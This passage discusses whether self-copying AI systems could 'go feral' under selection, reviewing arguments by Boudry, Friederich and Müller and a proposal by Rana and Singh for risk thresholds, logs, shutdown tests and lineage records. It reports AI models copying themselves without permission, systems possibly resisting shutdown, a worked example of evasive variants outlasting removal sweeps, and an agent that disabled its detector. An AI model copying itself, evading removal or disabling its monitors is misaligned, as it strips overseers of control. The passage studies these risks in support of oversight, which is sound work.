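Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case, where AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Blind selection could then make the systems selfish and dominant, and they might resist being switched off. Domestic animals similarly "go feral", as biologists call it, when they escape and breed freely. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, though this would not necessarily make people any safer.

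Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. In tests, AI models have already copied themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues describe this copying as a possible route to ecosystem selection, not as a product of evolution.

Imperfect attempts to remove such systems would favour the ones that are hardest to remove. Suppose each sweep of a network deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of the copies of an evasive variant, and the survivors then multiply equally fast until the next sweep. Each sweep increases the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies tenfold. If the variant starts as one copy in a thousand, it makes up about 1% of the population after one sweep, 9% after two and half after three.

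Boudry thinks this would lead to a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than to human extinction. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry notes an exception, that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but answers that feral AI would have to face domesticated AI as well as people. The exception still deserves a good deal of weight, because the feared AI is a more intelligent competitor, not a parasite.

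A reader of the essay argued in Boudry's favour that an escaped AI system would start with the traits its developers had trained into it, just as feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their domestic ancestors. The more a trait hindered copying, the faster it would fade.

Both sides support restrictions on self-copying agents. Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says "needs to be absolute and complete". That would be very hard to achieve for open models. Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that this principle has blocked useful technologies such as nuclear power, but still endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

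A rule of this kind needs some way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, propose checking an AI system and the software around it for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has some means of changing them, such as rewriting or merging.
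- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

Much ordinary AI development involves persistence, change and selection, so the main differences between a breeder's population and an ecosystem are the ability of systems to copy themselves and their access to the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine has persistence, change and selection, but a separate program chooses which agents become parents, and the agents had restricted network access.

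Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but the ones they suggest are mostly rules for developers. Two would ban systems that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without human involvement. The others would require measures such as independent logs of risky actions and shutdown tests. These rules would be easier to enforce than a general warning, but they don't specify how much selection or inheritance is too much. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Such records helped researchers catch the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that had disabled its detector.
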